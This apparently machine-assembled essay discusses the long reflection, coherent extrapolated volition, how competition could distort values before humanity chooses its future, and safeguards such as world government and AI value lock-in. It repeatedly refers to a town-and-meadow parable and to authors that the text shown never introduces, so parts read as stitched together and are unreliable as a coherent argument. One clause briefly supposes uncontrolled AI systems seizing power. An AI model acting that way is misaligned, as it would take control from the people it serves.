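The long reflection is a proposed period of safety in which humanity works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. The philosopher Toby Ord makes it the middle stage of a three-part plan in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reduce the risk of destroying its long-term prospects to a low level and keep it there. It would then consider which kinds of future are best, and only afterwards try to bring one about. People would need enough confidence in the broad direction before each irreversible step, but Ord doesn't expect the reflection to settle every question, or everyone to stop work and study ethics. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill describes a similar stable period, safe from disaster, in which people could debate what a flourishing society would be like.

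In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a plan in which a very capable AI system would do the reflecting on people's behalf. The system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had longer to grow together and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would then act on the wishes that these improved people had in common. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, but he asks for the wrong box. A helper who knows where the diamond is gives him the other box, because Fred would have asked for that one if he had known.

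In the town, a long reflection would fence off the meadow for a century while the residents read, travelled and argued. An extrapolation would take the residents as they were on one day and calculate where reading and arguing would lead them. The choice of day would matter a great deal. The rivalry couldn't have affected a calculation run in year zero, but one run in year fifty would start from people who love brick, some of whom would wish to love it more.

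Both plans accept that people may start with mistaken or confused values, and rely on reflection to improve those values. The question is which kinds of damage reflection can repair.

### Who reflects, what they want and what moves them

By the time anyone reflects, competition may have altered who takes part, what those people want, and which arguments and experiences move them.

In the town, the families who liked quiet had left long before the vote, and the councillor's son had stayed but wanted something new. A change in what moves people is harder to notice than either of these. The school had replaced music with bookkeeping, and few residents under forty had ever spent an afternoon in an unworked field. Suppose an old woman told the council about the larks that used to nest in those fields. The younger councillors would listen politely and feel nothing, though they would talk until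 midnight about a drawing of a better kiln.

An illustration with invented numbers shows why a change in what moves people matters most. Let x be the share of the meadow that someone would leave unbuilt. Reflection takes place in rounds, and in each round the person's view moves halfway towards a target, which is the view that the arguments and experiences they find convincing support. If the target is 0.7, the view after one round is

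x′ = x + (0.7 − x)/2

Someone who starts at 0.9 moves to 0.8 and then 0.75, while someone who starts at 0.2 moves to 0.45 and then 0.575. Each round halves the gap between them, so it shrinks from 0.7 to about 0.02 after five rounds and less than 0.001 after ten. The table compares this with a case in which the target is 0.3 because competition has changed what people find convincing.

| Rounds of reflection | Target 0.7, start at 0.9 | Target 0.7, start at 0.2 | Target 0.3, start at 0.9 | Target 0.3, start at 0.2 |
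|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.900 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 0.638 | 0.375 | 0.288 |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.301 | 0.300 |

As long as everyone has the same target, it hardly matters who takes part. If nine tenths of the participants start at 0.9 and the rest at 0.2, the average view starts at 0.83. If selection has reversed those proportions, it starts at 0.27. After ten rounds of reflection, both averages are about 0.70. Reflection has corrected the effects of selection, and it would also correct the effects of adaptation that had changed only people's starting views.

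Reflection can't correct a change in the target, because it moves people towards the new target. The participants would also see no sign that the target had changed. They would have listened to every argument, and people who began far apart would have ended up agreeing, just as they would have if the target had stayed at 0.7.

Who takes part matters again if people move towards different targets. Suppose four fifths of the participants move towards 0.3 and the rest towards 0.7. Their average view settles at 0.38, and more rounds won't change it. Selection can therefore do lasting damage if it favours people who respond to the wrong things, but not if it only favours people who start with the wrong opinions.

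Starting points matter if the same person could settle on more than one view. Suppose that reflection draws each person towards 0.3 or 0.8, whichever is nearer to their starting view. The dividing line is 0.55, so a rivalry that lowered a resident's view from 0.6 to 0.5 before the debate would lower their final view from 0.8 to 0.3, a drop five times as large.

This is only an illustration. Views about the future aren't single numbers, and nobody knows whether reflection leads people towards any fixed view or whether competition could change what that view is.

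### Does past agreement show that people will converge?

*Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* series, concludes that even under reasonably good conditions, it is unlikely that most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. The essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so people could agree on nearly everything and still miss that range.

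One reason for hope, according to Assadi, is that many disagreements about values may really be about facts. He imagines a socialist and a conservative who each hand out political pamphlets to benefit the public. If they differ mainly over how to solve social problems, better social science could lead them to agree. Similarly, some of the town's councillors may favour brickmaking because they believe that idle land makes towns poor. Evidence could change their minds, but it would do less to change councillors who simply love the brickworks.

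People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. But these things help with almost any aim, so the agreement may not last once people have plenty of them and turn to what they want for its own sake. Forethought compares the theory that a life goes well when it is pleasant with the theory that it goes well when you get what you want. Curing diseases now is good on both theories. With much more advanced technology, though, a life designed for maximum pleasure might be uniform bliss with hardly any wants, which, on the second theory, could be worse than an ordinary life.

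Pressure can also produce agreement. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. The change may well have been for the better, but their agreement isn't evidence that they reached this view through independent reflection. People could likewise mistake agreement after a long competition for the result of independent reflection.

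People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who have gone ten metres from the same spot and are still close together, but might be far apart after a hundred miles. The essay suggests that reflection may be partly a random walk, which would separate people instead of uniting them.

If reflection were a random walk, it wouldn't correct the effects of competition either. As with random value drift, individuals' changes of view would roughly cancel out across a large group, so the group's average view would stay about where competition had left it.

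Moral progress seems to offer better evidence of convergence, but its causes are uncertain. Over the past few centuries, many societies have rejected slavery and accepted democracy and women's rights. If people changed their views because they became wiser and better educated, the process might continue. But Forethought lists other possible causes, including the economic advantages of liberal societies after industrialisation and pressure to conform from international trade. Progress driven by these pressures could stop or reverse if AI systems took over human work. We would also probably regard the trend as progress whatever its cause, because it shaped our own values.

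Groups that suffered injustice often drove past reforms by protesting and organising. Chickens can't do this, although people slaughter roughly 200 million of them a day. Digital workers designed never to complain couldn't do it either. If competition favoured such workers, people who reflected later might never encounter the kind of protest that changed minds in the past, and more time for debate would not make up for its absence.

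### If there are moral facts to discover

Moral realism, as Assadi uses the term, holds that some facts about what is good don't depend on what anyone thinks, and that people can investigate them rationally. He compares ethics with physics. Future people will presumably understand physics very well, and if morality is the same kind of subject, they may also come to understand it well and agree about it.

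Assadi discusses moral convergence as a way to prevent an evolutionary future, because people who share unselfish aims cooperate more easily. In that case, convergence would come early enough to stop the competition. Relying on convergence after competition is riskier, because people must still be able to discover the moral facts and be willing to act on them, and competition may have affected both.

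The comparison with physics is less reassuring about whether people would discover their mistakes about value. An engineer with a false theory of materials builds bridges that fall down, which gives even a ruthless employer a reason to find the error. But if the town is wrong to put kilns on its meadow, the kilns still work and the bricks still sell. Competition therefore gives people a reason to keep the abilities that help them correct mistakes in engineering, but not necessarily those that help them correct mistakes about value.

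Bostrom's mindless outsourcers are an extreme case because they would no longer be conscious. They might still be able to analyse moral arguments, but if understanding why pain is bad requires having felt something, reflection would not give them that understanding.

Forethought distinguishes two views of moral motivation. Internalists think that sincerely believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it, while externalists think that someone could believe it and not care. If internalism is true, people may avoid learning moral facts that would make them act against their interests, whereas if externalism is true, they may learn the facts and carry on as before. Many people will recognise both reactions from being told they should give more to charity. A council whose members rose by cutting costs might be especially prone to either reaction.

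Forethought also expects that if realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very strange. Arguments for it would therefore have to persuade people to want something very different from what they already wanted. The essay compares this task to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. Even a superintelligent adviser might fail, because an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them in an afternoon.

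Reflection still has its best chance if moral realism is true, because there would be moral facts for people to discover whatever their history. Carlsmith thinks he is less sure that realism is false than most people in his intellectual community are. He thinks the strongest objection is that it's hard to see how people could have access to moral facts, but points out that mathematics and consciousness raise similar puzzles. He therefore wants humanity to end up able to notice and respond if realism is true, an ability that would have to survive the competition.

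### If value depends on the person reflecting

Subjectivists deny that there are moral facts independent of what anyone wants. On the simplest version, an outcome is better for you if you prefer it. On a more sophisticated version, it is better for you if you would prefer it after idealised reflection, for instance with full information and no confusion. Assadi thinks people might still converge if they all idealised their values in the same way and reached the same results. But he allows that there may be no single correct way to idealise, and that people who start with different values may reach different results even if they use the same procedure.

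In a 2021 essay, Carlsmith examines the sophisticated version, which had been something like his own best guess. He gives examples of mistakes that it handles well. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but would stop caring about its happiness if he knew that aliens had built it and that it feels nothing. Betty feels passionate about a cause, but would reject those feelings if she learned that they came from a wish to impress a friend. Some of the brick-loving councillors may be like Betty, and might reject their admiration for the works if they read the town's records and saw how it had followed the price of bricks.

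Carlsmith imagines a harder case, a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. If ideal reflection includes reading everything, her idealised self is an egoist. She now regards the book as brainwashing, but after reading it she would say it gave her insight, and a subjectivist can't decide between these views by asking which is true.

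One possible test is whether the persuasion would have worked equally well for any conclusion. A pattern of flashing lights that could make people believe anything seems a bad reason to believe something. But Carlsmith notes that people become attached to their home towns in much the same way, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. The councillor's son would probably have come to love fishing if he had grown up in a fishing town, and many people wouldn't see that as a defect in his love of brick.

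A subjectivist who wants to rely on reflection has to say which process of reflection counts. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose one:

- A neutral standard, such as full information, doesn't refer to anyone's attitudes. But a mind that knew everything would be so unlike a human being that it isn't clear why its wishes should have authority over a person's. The order in which it learned things might also affect what it ended up wanting.
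- The person's present attitudes could decide. Then the council of year fifty would reflect in whatever way it already preferred, and people who had learned to judge everything by output might judge arguments that way too.
- The attitudes of the idealised person could decide. This is circular, and it rules out very little. If someone brainwashed you into wanting only paperclips, you would probably approve of the brainwashing, because it had taught you the importance of paperclips.

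The brainwashing example also shows why the council's satisfaction with its own values proves so little.

People who agree on a moral theory could still have a lot left to decide. Forethought imagines two people who both become classical utilitarians, meaning that they want as much happiness as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which brains or computers produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including some that nobody has ever had. If there are no moral facts to settle these questions, Forethought sees no reason why different people should reach the same answers through reflection. Earlier competition could influence their answer to each question without making them contradict themselves.

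Carlsmith allows that reflection may be useful even if his possible idealised selves don't fully converge. They might disagree about a great deal, but he doubts that many of them would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as they could. Reflection could therefore rule out many terrible futures without picking the best one. This is some comfort to people who defer a choice, but it applies to selves that start from present human values. The more competition changes those values before reflection begins, the less anyone can count on reflection to rule out the same futures.

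Carlsmith also thinks that people can't avoid creating some of their values by choosing them. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out to be a villain. Carlsmith's answer is that the friend can refuse to follow that villain. If Carlsmith is right, a long reflection would partly be a series of decisions about what to become, made by people who had come through the competition.

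### What deferral puts at risk

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that betting on convergence is safe only for people who don't yet know what they want, since someone with firm convictions could lose something worth fighting for. The argument that the bet is safe for everyone has two parts. If different ways of reflecting would lead to the same place, people gain by waiting to find out where it is. If they wouldn't, no result is better than another, so waiting does no harm. In the town, a resident who had no idea what to do with the meadow had a lot to gain from the delay, but one who was sure it should stay as it was had little to gain and could lose it.

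How much competition matters depends on how wide a range of starting points would lead to the same conclusion after reflection. Forethought describes three possibilities. If humans, aliens and AI systems would all largely converge, fifty years of brickmaking should make little difference, provided the residents can still reflect well. If humans would converge only with one another, because they start out so similar, competition could prevent this by making them less alike, or it could move them all to a starting point that leads to a different conclusion. If hardly anyone would converge, people would disagree even without competition, which would mainly affect whose views prevailed.

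Forethought thinks convergence among humans alone, though a common hope, is less plausible than the other two possibilities. If very few possible futures are among the best, shared human preferences are probably too vague to guide everyone towards them. Something about the world itself would have to lead people there, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, and that should work on aliens too.

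Reflection may not need to convince everyone, because groups with different values could trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant and fairly ordinary utopia, while a minority want as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. Forethought suggests that the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other reachable galaxies to the minority, giving each group nearly everything it wanted. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. The arguments in the essay, including those about trade, raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. But a minority can trade only if it still has something to offer after the competition. It also needs partners who want something besides more territory, so it could not trade with locusts.

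### Our own values came from competition too

The residents of year zero loved meadows partly because of how their ancestors had lived, and those ancestors had also competed. If competition makes values suspect, the residents' values may be as suspect as the council's.

The philosopher Sharon Street developed a general version of this problem in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She starts by claiming that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. For example, people think they should care for their children, and creatures who thought so left more descendants. Darwin remarked that if humans had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

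Street then asks realists how this influence is related to the moral facts. If there is no relation, selection could have led people to the truth only by a remarkable coincidence, which she compares to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If there is a relation, the realist presumably has to claim that our ancestors did better because they could detect moral facts. Street thinks this is poor science, since a simpler explanation is that caring for children leads to more surviving children, whether or not it is good. She concludes that people should give up realism, not their values. On her view, what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things, so there is no independent truth that selection could have led people away from.

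David Enoch replied in 2010 that realists can explain why our values match the moral facts without claiming that we detect those facts. Selection favours creatures who value their survival and whatever promotes it. If survival is at least somewhat good, their values will roughly fit the moral facts, even though those facts had no influence on them. Critics object that this assumes the kind of judgement that Street has called into question. Katia Vavova (2014) answered that her opponents need such assumptions too, because they can't show that evolution has probably misled us about what is good without some idea of what is good.

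Another reply is that evolution gave people a general ability to reason, which they can use on questions that had nothing to do with survival. For example, people can prove theorems about prime numbers, even though this didn't help their ancestors have more children. They may likewise be able to work out that a stranger's pain matters as much as a cousin's, although selection favoured concern for cousins.

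Neither reply shows that further competition would be harmless. Enoch's reply works for the past if what selection rewarded, such as survival and care for others, happens to be good. A future competition might reward something else, such as never wanting to stop work. The reply about reasoning works only if people can still follow an argument to an unprofitable conclusion. A realist could therefore accept either reply, trust present values to some extent, and still expect future competition to make values worse.

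### Should descendants' values change?

Millidge argues that competition has at least produced some values that people recognise as good, and he rejects the idea that human values are an arbitrary set of instructions of unknown origin. In an online discussion of his talk, one commenter accepted that competition needn't produce goodness in general. The commenter thought it might often produce cooperation, but that humans might not be included and the result might not resemble what we call good. Another participant pointed out that humans' treatment of other animals isn't encouraging.

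Millidge's account is compatible with Bostrom's warning that competition could eliminate much of what we value. Evidence that competition produced good values in the past is relevant to the future only to the extent that conditions are similar.

Hanson is less worried about such changes. The writer Scott Alexander fears that competition will eventually force our descendants to give up everything they value to stay alive. Hanson answers that life has competed for four billion years, and that the lives of creatures with brains seem to have been worth living on average. He accepts that his descendants' values will change, as his ancestors' did. For example, people might get so used to communicating by text that they lose interest in sound, and music becomes a minority taste. He doesn't think that would be terrible, and certainly not bad enough to justify desperate measures to prevent it.

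Hanson also asks which values Alexander wants to protect. People who want to keep human values fixed must mean values more general than tastes in films and clothes, which always change, but more specific than the wish to have descendants, which competition would preserve anyway. He says Alexander hasn't specified how general these values are or explained why everyone else should care about them.

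This is a fair challenge, but Hanson's own forecast makes it harder to be as calm as he is. He describes the likely changes as modest, yet he expects that if competition continues, our descendants will come to value reproduction directly and in the abstract, after which their values will never need to change again. Losing an interest in music is a small change by comparison. If the wish to reproduce replaced other aims instead of joining them, his prediction would be close to what Alexander fears.

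*The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, a post on Hanson's blog, suggests an origin for the opposing attitude. Foragers typically believe that a group must use shared norms to stop dangerous competition from undermining its values. The post argues that weak selection between cultures, along with wealth, health and peace, has let modern people drift back towards forager attitudes. If this is right, present conditions may allow people to indulge the worry about deferred choice. But a belief's origin doesn't show that it is false, and contented acceptance of change also has an evolutionary history.

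### Worse by whose standard?

C. S. Lewis raises an objection that applies to anyone who tries to prevent such changes in values. His book *The Abolition of Man*, which Carlsmith discusses, imagines a generation with enough scientific power to decide what all later generations will value. Lewis calls the few people in charge the conditioners. He thought earlier teachers passed on a morality that they believed also applied to themselves. The conditioners don't believe in an objective morality, so they shape the young to suit their own purposes, as a poultry-keeper does with chickens. As Carlsmith presents the objection, even coherent extrapolated volition would only let the arbitrary preferences of people now alive determine the future.

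If the residents of year zero had arranged for their grandchildren to love meadows, they would have been conditioners on a small scale. Anyone who says the brickmaking vote was worse than what those residents wanted has to name a standard. At least three are available, and they can lead to different conclusions.

The vote was clearly worse by the residents' own standards, because hardly any of them wanted a factory, and we don't need a theory of ethics to judge that. But people who put off a decision because they distrust their present values can't treat every departure from those values as a loss, or they would have no reason to wait.

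People can judge a change in values by how it happened. A resident of year zero might accept her grandchildren's vote for brickmaking if they had known both kilns and meadows, listened to people who disagreed, and found good reasons to prefer the kilns. She would be much less likely to accept it if the meadow's defenders had left because they couldn't earn a living. People can therefore answer Hanson's challenge by saying which ways of changing values they would trust, instead of listing values that must never change.

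The council may also have gone wrong by its own standards. Suppose its members think people shouldn't admire something merely because it once paid well. The town's records could then help a lot, because members who learn the history of their taste for brick have a reason to question it. But competition may also have weakened this principle, and councillors who no longer hold it could read the same records and see no reason to question their taste.

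Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences helps explain what might be wrong even if the council is satisfied. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's preference adjusts to what he can get, without his choosing or noticing it. Elster argues that the fox's opinion can't justify keeping the grapes from him, because he holds it only because he couldn't have them. If the councillors disdain the orchard only because the town couldn't afford one for fifty years, their disdain can't justify refusing to plant it either.

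Elster separates this process from learning and from deliberate efforts to change one's own character, neither of which he considers suspect in the same way. So if the councillors planted a few trees, lived with them for some years and still preferred kilns, the charge of sour grapes would be much weaker. The charge also doesn't fit the councillor's son very well. He has come to love something else, rather than consoling himself for the loss of an orchard, and he would still love it if he discovered that orchards are pleasant.

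A correct standard, if one exists, might condemn the council's vote, but it might also condemn the residents who wanted cottages. Competition could have improved the town's values by accident. But the council's judgement is doubtful because nothing in its history gave people a reason to be right about meadows. The town rewarded councillors for undercutting its neighbours' prices, and someone could do that very well and still be wrong about what land is for. Street's argument raises a similar doubt about the residents of year zero, so neither group can claim to have had a reliable guide. The earlier residents, however, still disagreed about orchards, cottages and open grass, and each option had supporters there to argue for it.

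## What could keep a later choice independent of earlier competition?

People who can't count on reflection to repair their successors' values have a reason to prevent the damage. The town's residents might have merged with their neighbours in year two, negotiated the river treaty decades sooner, or found a living that no rival could take from them. On the scale of a civilisation, the equivalents are a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, and a strong advantage for defence, any of which Assadi thinks could stop competition from deciding the future.

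### Three ways to relieve the pressure

A world government would have a monopoly on the legitimate use of force, so it could ban practices that give an advantage but that hardly anyone wants. A single council for all three towns could have closed the kilns without losing trade to anyone. Such a government might grow out of existing international bodies if they gained the power to enforce their decisions. At present they mostly offer or withhold benefits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it refuses aid to countries it believes are building nuclear weapons. A world government might also form if one country conquered the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to 15, and Assadi notes that a similar acceleration could take a country that already has 15 per cent to roughly 95.

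*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reports that Alexander Wendt, a leading theorist of international relations, considers a world government inevitable. Political units have grown from bands to empires and superpowers, which fits his prediction, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government would also have to last, and even a million years is only a small part of the time that the Earth can still support life. If it came about by conquest, the struggle might already have strongly shaped the conqueror's values. The new government could stop further change, but its choices would still reflect that earlier competition.

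Separate powers can sometimes agree on limits and enforce them without a common ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences to prevent overfishing. They divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for starting spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone fished every spot over a year. They monitored one another, and no outside authority had to step in.

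States are harder to hold to such a bargain. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger one would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving it 60 per cent of the disputed territory, but those gains might make it strong enough to demand more. Countries could place large deposits with a third party and lose them if they broke the treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it. But each side would have to be sure the other hadn't tampered with the machines. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for checking nuclear disarmament that was meant to look legitimate to experts reading the code but accept fake warheads as real. The winning program let an object with very little fissile material pass.

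Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid this problem by showing one another their code. Assadi isn't fully convinced, because systems that resemble today's may understand their own code little better than we understand our brains. So the main doubt about coordination is whether future technology will do more to expose cheating or to hide it.

If defence had a strong advantage, groups wouldn't need any agreement, because each could ignore its competitors without losing its future to them. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands didn't have to compete with farmers until ships could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will similarly isolate groups of galaxies from one another. Groups could compete hard until then and act on their values once they were safe, as Shulman's settlers would, but they might have to give up a lot of consumption in the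 meantime.

Nobody knows whether technology will favour defence any sooner. Economic competition can also change a group that is safe from invasion. A wall around the town would have kept out the neighbours' soldiers, but it wouldn't have replaced the income that families lost when the neighbours sold cheaper bricks.

### The chance that all three are absent

Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of these conditions. If it couldn't, the chance of such a future is at least the chance that all three are absent:

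P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

With chances of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the lower bound is 0.18. These numbers are only an illustration, and Assadi doesn't argue for any in particular. The true chance could be higher because a condition can hold without helping, as when a world government declines to restrain competition, or tries and fails. The formula also assumes that humanity survives and that uncontrolled AI systems don't seize power first. If there were a 10 per cent chance of either disaster happening, Assadi would multiply the result by 0.9, which gives about 0.16.

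His main point is that dismissing an evolutionary future requires a lot of confidence. To bring the bound down to about 1 per cent, you could be 99 per cent sure that a world government will exist, or give each condition a 78 per cent chance of holding if the ones before it don't.

### Conditions that arrive too late

When a choice is deferred, the timing of a condition also matters. A treaty in year two and a treaty in year fifty would both end the town's rivalry, but very different councils would then make the decision. Assadi's formula doesn't include timing, and the extension that follows is not his.

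Let L be the chance that a condition, if one arises at all, comes too late to prevent competition from changing the choosers' values. On the illustrative numbers, at least one condition arises with a probability of 0.82. The chance that competition either decides the future outright or changes the values of those who choose it is then at least

0.18 + 0.82 × L

If L is 30 per cent, this is about 0.43, more than twice the original bound. The table shows how the answer changes with L.

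| Chance that the condition comes too late | Chance that competition decides the future or changes the choosers' values |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 70% | 75% |

The total passes 50 per cent when L reaches 39 per cent. In this example, timing matters more than whether any particular condition ever holds. Halving the chance that there is no world government, from 60 to 30 per cent, lowers the total from 43 to 36 per cent, whereas halving L, from 30 to 15 per cent, lowers it to 30 per cent.

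A single value of L leaves out large differences between the conditions. On the same numbers, there is a 40 per cent chance of a world government, a 24 per cent chance of strong coordination without one, and an 18 per cent chance of a defensive advantage alone. Suppose a world government would come too late 10 per cent of the time, coordination 30 per cent and a defensive advantage 80 per cent. These late cases add 25.6 percentage points to the original 18 per cent chance that none of the three conditions holds, for a total of about 44 per cent. More than half of the addition comes from defence, although it is the least likely of the three. People who rely on the expansion of the universe to separate them could compete for billions of years before it does.

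In reality, some treaties come later than others, and one in year twenty-five would still cut short a rivalry that would otherwise last half a century. Reflection might also undo some of the change in values. If it did so in half of the late cases, the total in the main example would fall from 43 to 30 per cent.

### Protecting values in the meantime

Agents can try to protect their values while competition continues. Bostrom suggests a "safety pact" for a mind that is about to modify itself. The pact would let trusted agents reverse the modification if they believed the mind would not have approved of its effects beforehand. A digital mind could give this power to a copy of itself made before the change, for a set period.

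Humans can only approximate this. Before taking the job at the brickworks, the councillor's son might have asked his mother to make him leave if he stopped caring about the meadow.

An overseer has to tell corruption from moral learning, and both can look like mistakes to the person's earlier self. Someone who grew up approving of slavery might have chosen an overseer who would reverse any later sympathy for abolition. Competition makes the overseer's task harder if it produces many bad changes and few good ones. Suppose the overseer judges each change correctly 80 per cent of the time. If 10 of every 100 changes are improvements, the overseer keeps 8 of them but also lets through 18 of the 90 corruptions, so most of the surviving changes are corruptions. If half of the changes were improvements, 80 per cent of the surviving changes would be improvements.

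A long series of small changes can also defeat a safety pact. Suppose a mind gives music a weight of 0.6, and its overseer permits any change that lowers the weight by 0.03 or less. If each new version of the mind appoints a copy of itself as the next overseer, ten changes of 0.02 will lower the weight to 0.4 without any overseer objecting. Keeping the first overseer in charge would prevent this, but it might know less and less about the world in which later versions of the mind live. Like any check on fidelity, the overseer's review also takes time.

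Bostrom's more ambitious proposal is to change what competition rewards. A government could tax practices that threaten a valued way of life and subsidise the way of life itself, until those who follow it do as well as everyone else. In the scenario of the mindless outsourcers, it would tax those who hire outside mental modules and subsidise minds that do their own thinking. Bostrom prefers this to a ban because outsourcing could continue wherever it was most productive. The government also wouldn't have to eliminate other kinds of agents, many of which might be harmless or useful.

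Suppose half the minds in a population love music and the other half only want to work. If the number of music-lovers grows by 4 per cent a year and the number of workers by 6 per cent, only 13 per cent of the population will love music after a century. A transfer from the workers to the music-lovers could bring both growth rates to 5 per cent and keep the population evenly divided.

Bostrom doubts that private spending would achieve the same result. A million people might want music-lovers to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one donation would make almost no difference, so they spend the money on something else. Stronger agents might also steal from the music-lovers or persuade governments to favour the stronger agents' interests. Even if the music-lovers' property was safe, their values could gradually change.

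The tax works only if the government has no outside rivals. A neighbouring state of the same initial size, populated entirely by workers, would grow by 6 per cent a year. After 73 years, the state with the subsidies would be half as large as its neighbour. Its leaders might foresee this and cancel the subsidies before then. Bostrom therefore argues that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would face no outside competition that could select against its policies.

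A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or a widely shared moral code that included its own enforcement. If it expanded into space, it could require every settler to want to obey its basic laws and to pass that wish on, and it could delay settlement until it knew how to ensure this. But somebody would still have to decide which ways of life deserved a subsidy. If competition had already changed the values of those in charge, they might subsidise the activities that competition had favoured.

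Advanced AI might preserve values more directly. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that it could maintain values and institutions for very long periods. Artificial general intelligence, as Assadi uses the term, could do almost all human work more cheaply or effectively than people can. He notes that people now pass information to the future mainly in writing, which always loses something. AI systems could store a very detailed account of someone's values, correct errors in it and defend the computers that held it. If the systems' goals drifted, their owners might be able to reset them to an earlier state. If such systems also enforced the laws and made the most important decisions, their original goals might govern indefinitely.

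This would protect the residents' values from the brick trade, but it would also preserve any moral errors in those values. A slave-owning society with such a system might have made slavery permanent, because the system would have treated abolitionism as drift and corrected it.

A less drastic option would be to preserve the values without giving them power. An AI system could learn to argue as the residents of year zero would have, then join the council's debate fifty years later without a vote. The meadow would have an advocate that had never depended on bricks for a living. The councillors could hear its arguments, though they might still not be moved by them.

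### What ending competition could cost

A world government lets its leaders choose the future, and they may choose something terrible. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2005) that the best thing about totalitarian regimes is that the main ones didn't last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Chinese resumed relatively normal lives after Mao died.

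A global regime could last longer. In a passage that Assadi quotes, Caplan argues that its elites would have no outside world in which to see a better way of life, and that its economy could stagnate without falling behind anyone else's. Stagnation might help the regime, since a rule against all change is easier to apply than a rule against dangerous changes. In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan wrote that a totalitarian world order is probably more likely than most people think.

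Technology that preserves values would add to this danger. In both of Caplan's examples, conditions improved after a ruler died. A ruler who had stopped ageing could stay in power indefinitely, and so could AI systems that enforced a dead ruler's wishes.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, permanent totalitarian rule isn't particularly likely, because a regime that attempted it would face serious technical problems and widespread resistance. But the article also accepts that institutions strong enough to police dangerous technology worldwide could come under totalitarian control. Bostrom likewise warns that creating a singleton could increase the risk of permanent global oppression.

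The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* includes the objection that even a mild world government would leave its critics with nowhere to go. In the town, leaving had mixed effects. When the families who liked quiet moved away, the meadow lost its defenders, but those families could live as they wished somewhere else. Under a world government, such families might remain in the electorate because they could not leave.

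A world government could also decay. Assadi notes Hanson's point that organisms, firms, legal systems and software all seem to rot with age, and a government might perform worse without competitors. Its leaders could set up competition among firms or provinces to expose failure, but they would have to ensure that the contests rewarded good performance without rewarding the values they were trying to keep out of power.

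These drawbacks count most against a world government. Coordination among separate states leaves people more places to go and more governments to compare, and Assadi suggests that it may be more promising to promote. But such coordination may also break down more easily, so people who prefer it as a safeguard against tyranny may have to accept a greater risk that competition resumes.

### Choosing early, waiting, or protecting the choice

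People who foresee these problems could choose their future early, defer the whole decision, or settle only the conditions under which their successors will decide.

Choosing early gives competition the least time to change anyone's values. The residents of year zero could plant the orchard and bind their descendants to keep it. But they put off the decision because they didn't trust themselves to make it during a bitter rivalry, and planting the orchard could make their mistakes permanent. They would also need a way to enforce the choice, since the council might dig up the orchard in the first bad year if the three towns couldn't restrain one another. Towns with that power, however, might use it to leave the meadow alone while they thought. Choosing early is therefore most attractive when people can restrain competition now but expect to lose that ability.

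Deferring everything leaves the most options open, but whether it is worth the risk depends on how likely competition is to interfere with the later choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an early choice has a 50 per cent chance of turning out well. A later choice has an 80 per cent chance if competition hasn't affected it, but only a 20 per cent chance if competition has changed the choosers' values or decided the future for them. If the probability of interference is 43 per cent, as in the earlier example, waiting has a 54 per cent chance of turning out well, slightly better than choosing early. Choosing early becomes better once L exceeds 39 per cent.

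If safeguards could reduce L from 30 to 10 per cent, waiting would have a 64 per cent chance of turning out well. The safeguards would then be worth adopting as long as their side effects, including tyranny and decay, reduced that chance by less than 10 percentage points.

Modest safeguards could help protect the later choice without settling what the meadow is for. To limit the effect of selection on the decision, the town could fence the meadow, give families who leave a continuing vote on its use, and fix each household's share of the vote regardless of wealth. To limit adaptation, the school could keep its music lessons and take every child to the meadow in spring. The council could also require two votes, ten years apart, so that people who had grown up in peace had a say. This would provide some of the protections of a long reflection before the rivalry ended.

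The rules would still reflect the values of the people who wrote them. Giving departed families a vote, for example, favours those who liked the town as it was. Some rules would also put the town at a disadvantage, since it would lose the rent from the brickworks because of the fence, and the school would have less time to teach bookkeeping. Unless the neighbours accepted similar limits, the council would come under pressure to repeal the rules. Making them impossible to repeal would prevent this, but any mistakes in them would also become permanent.

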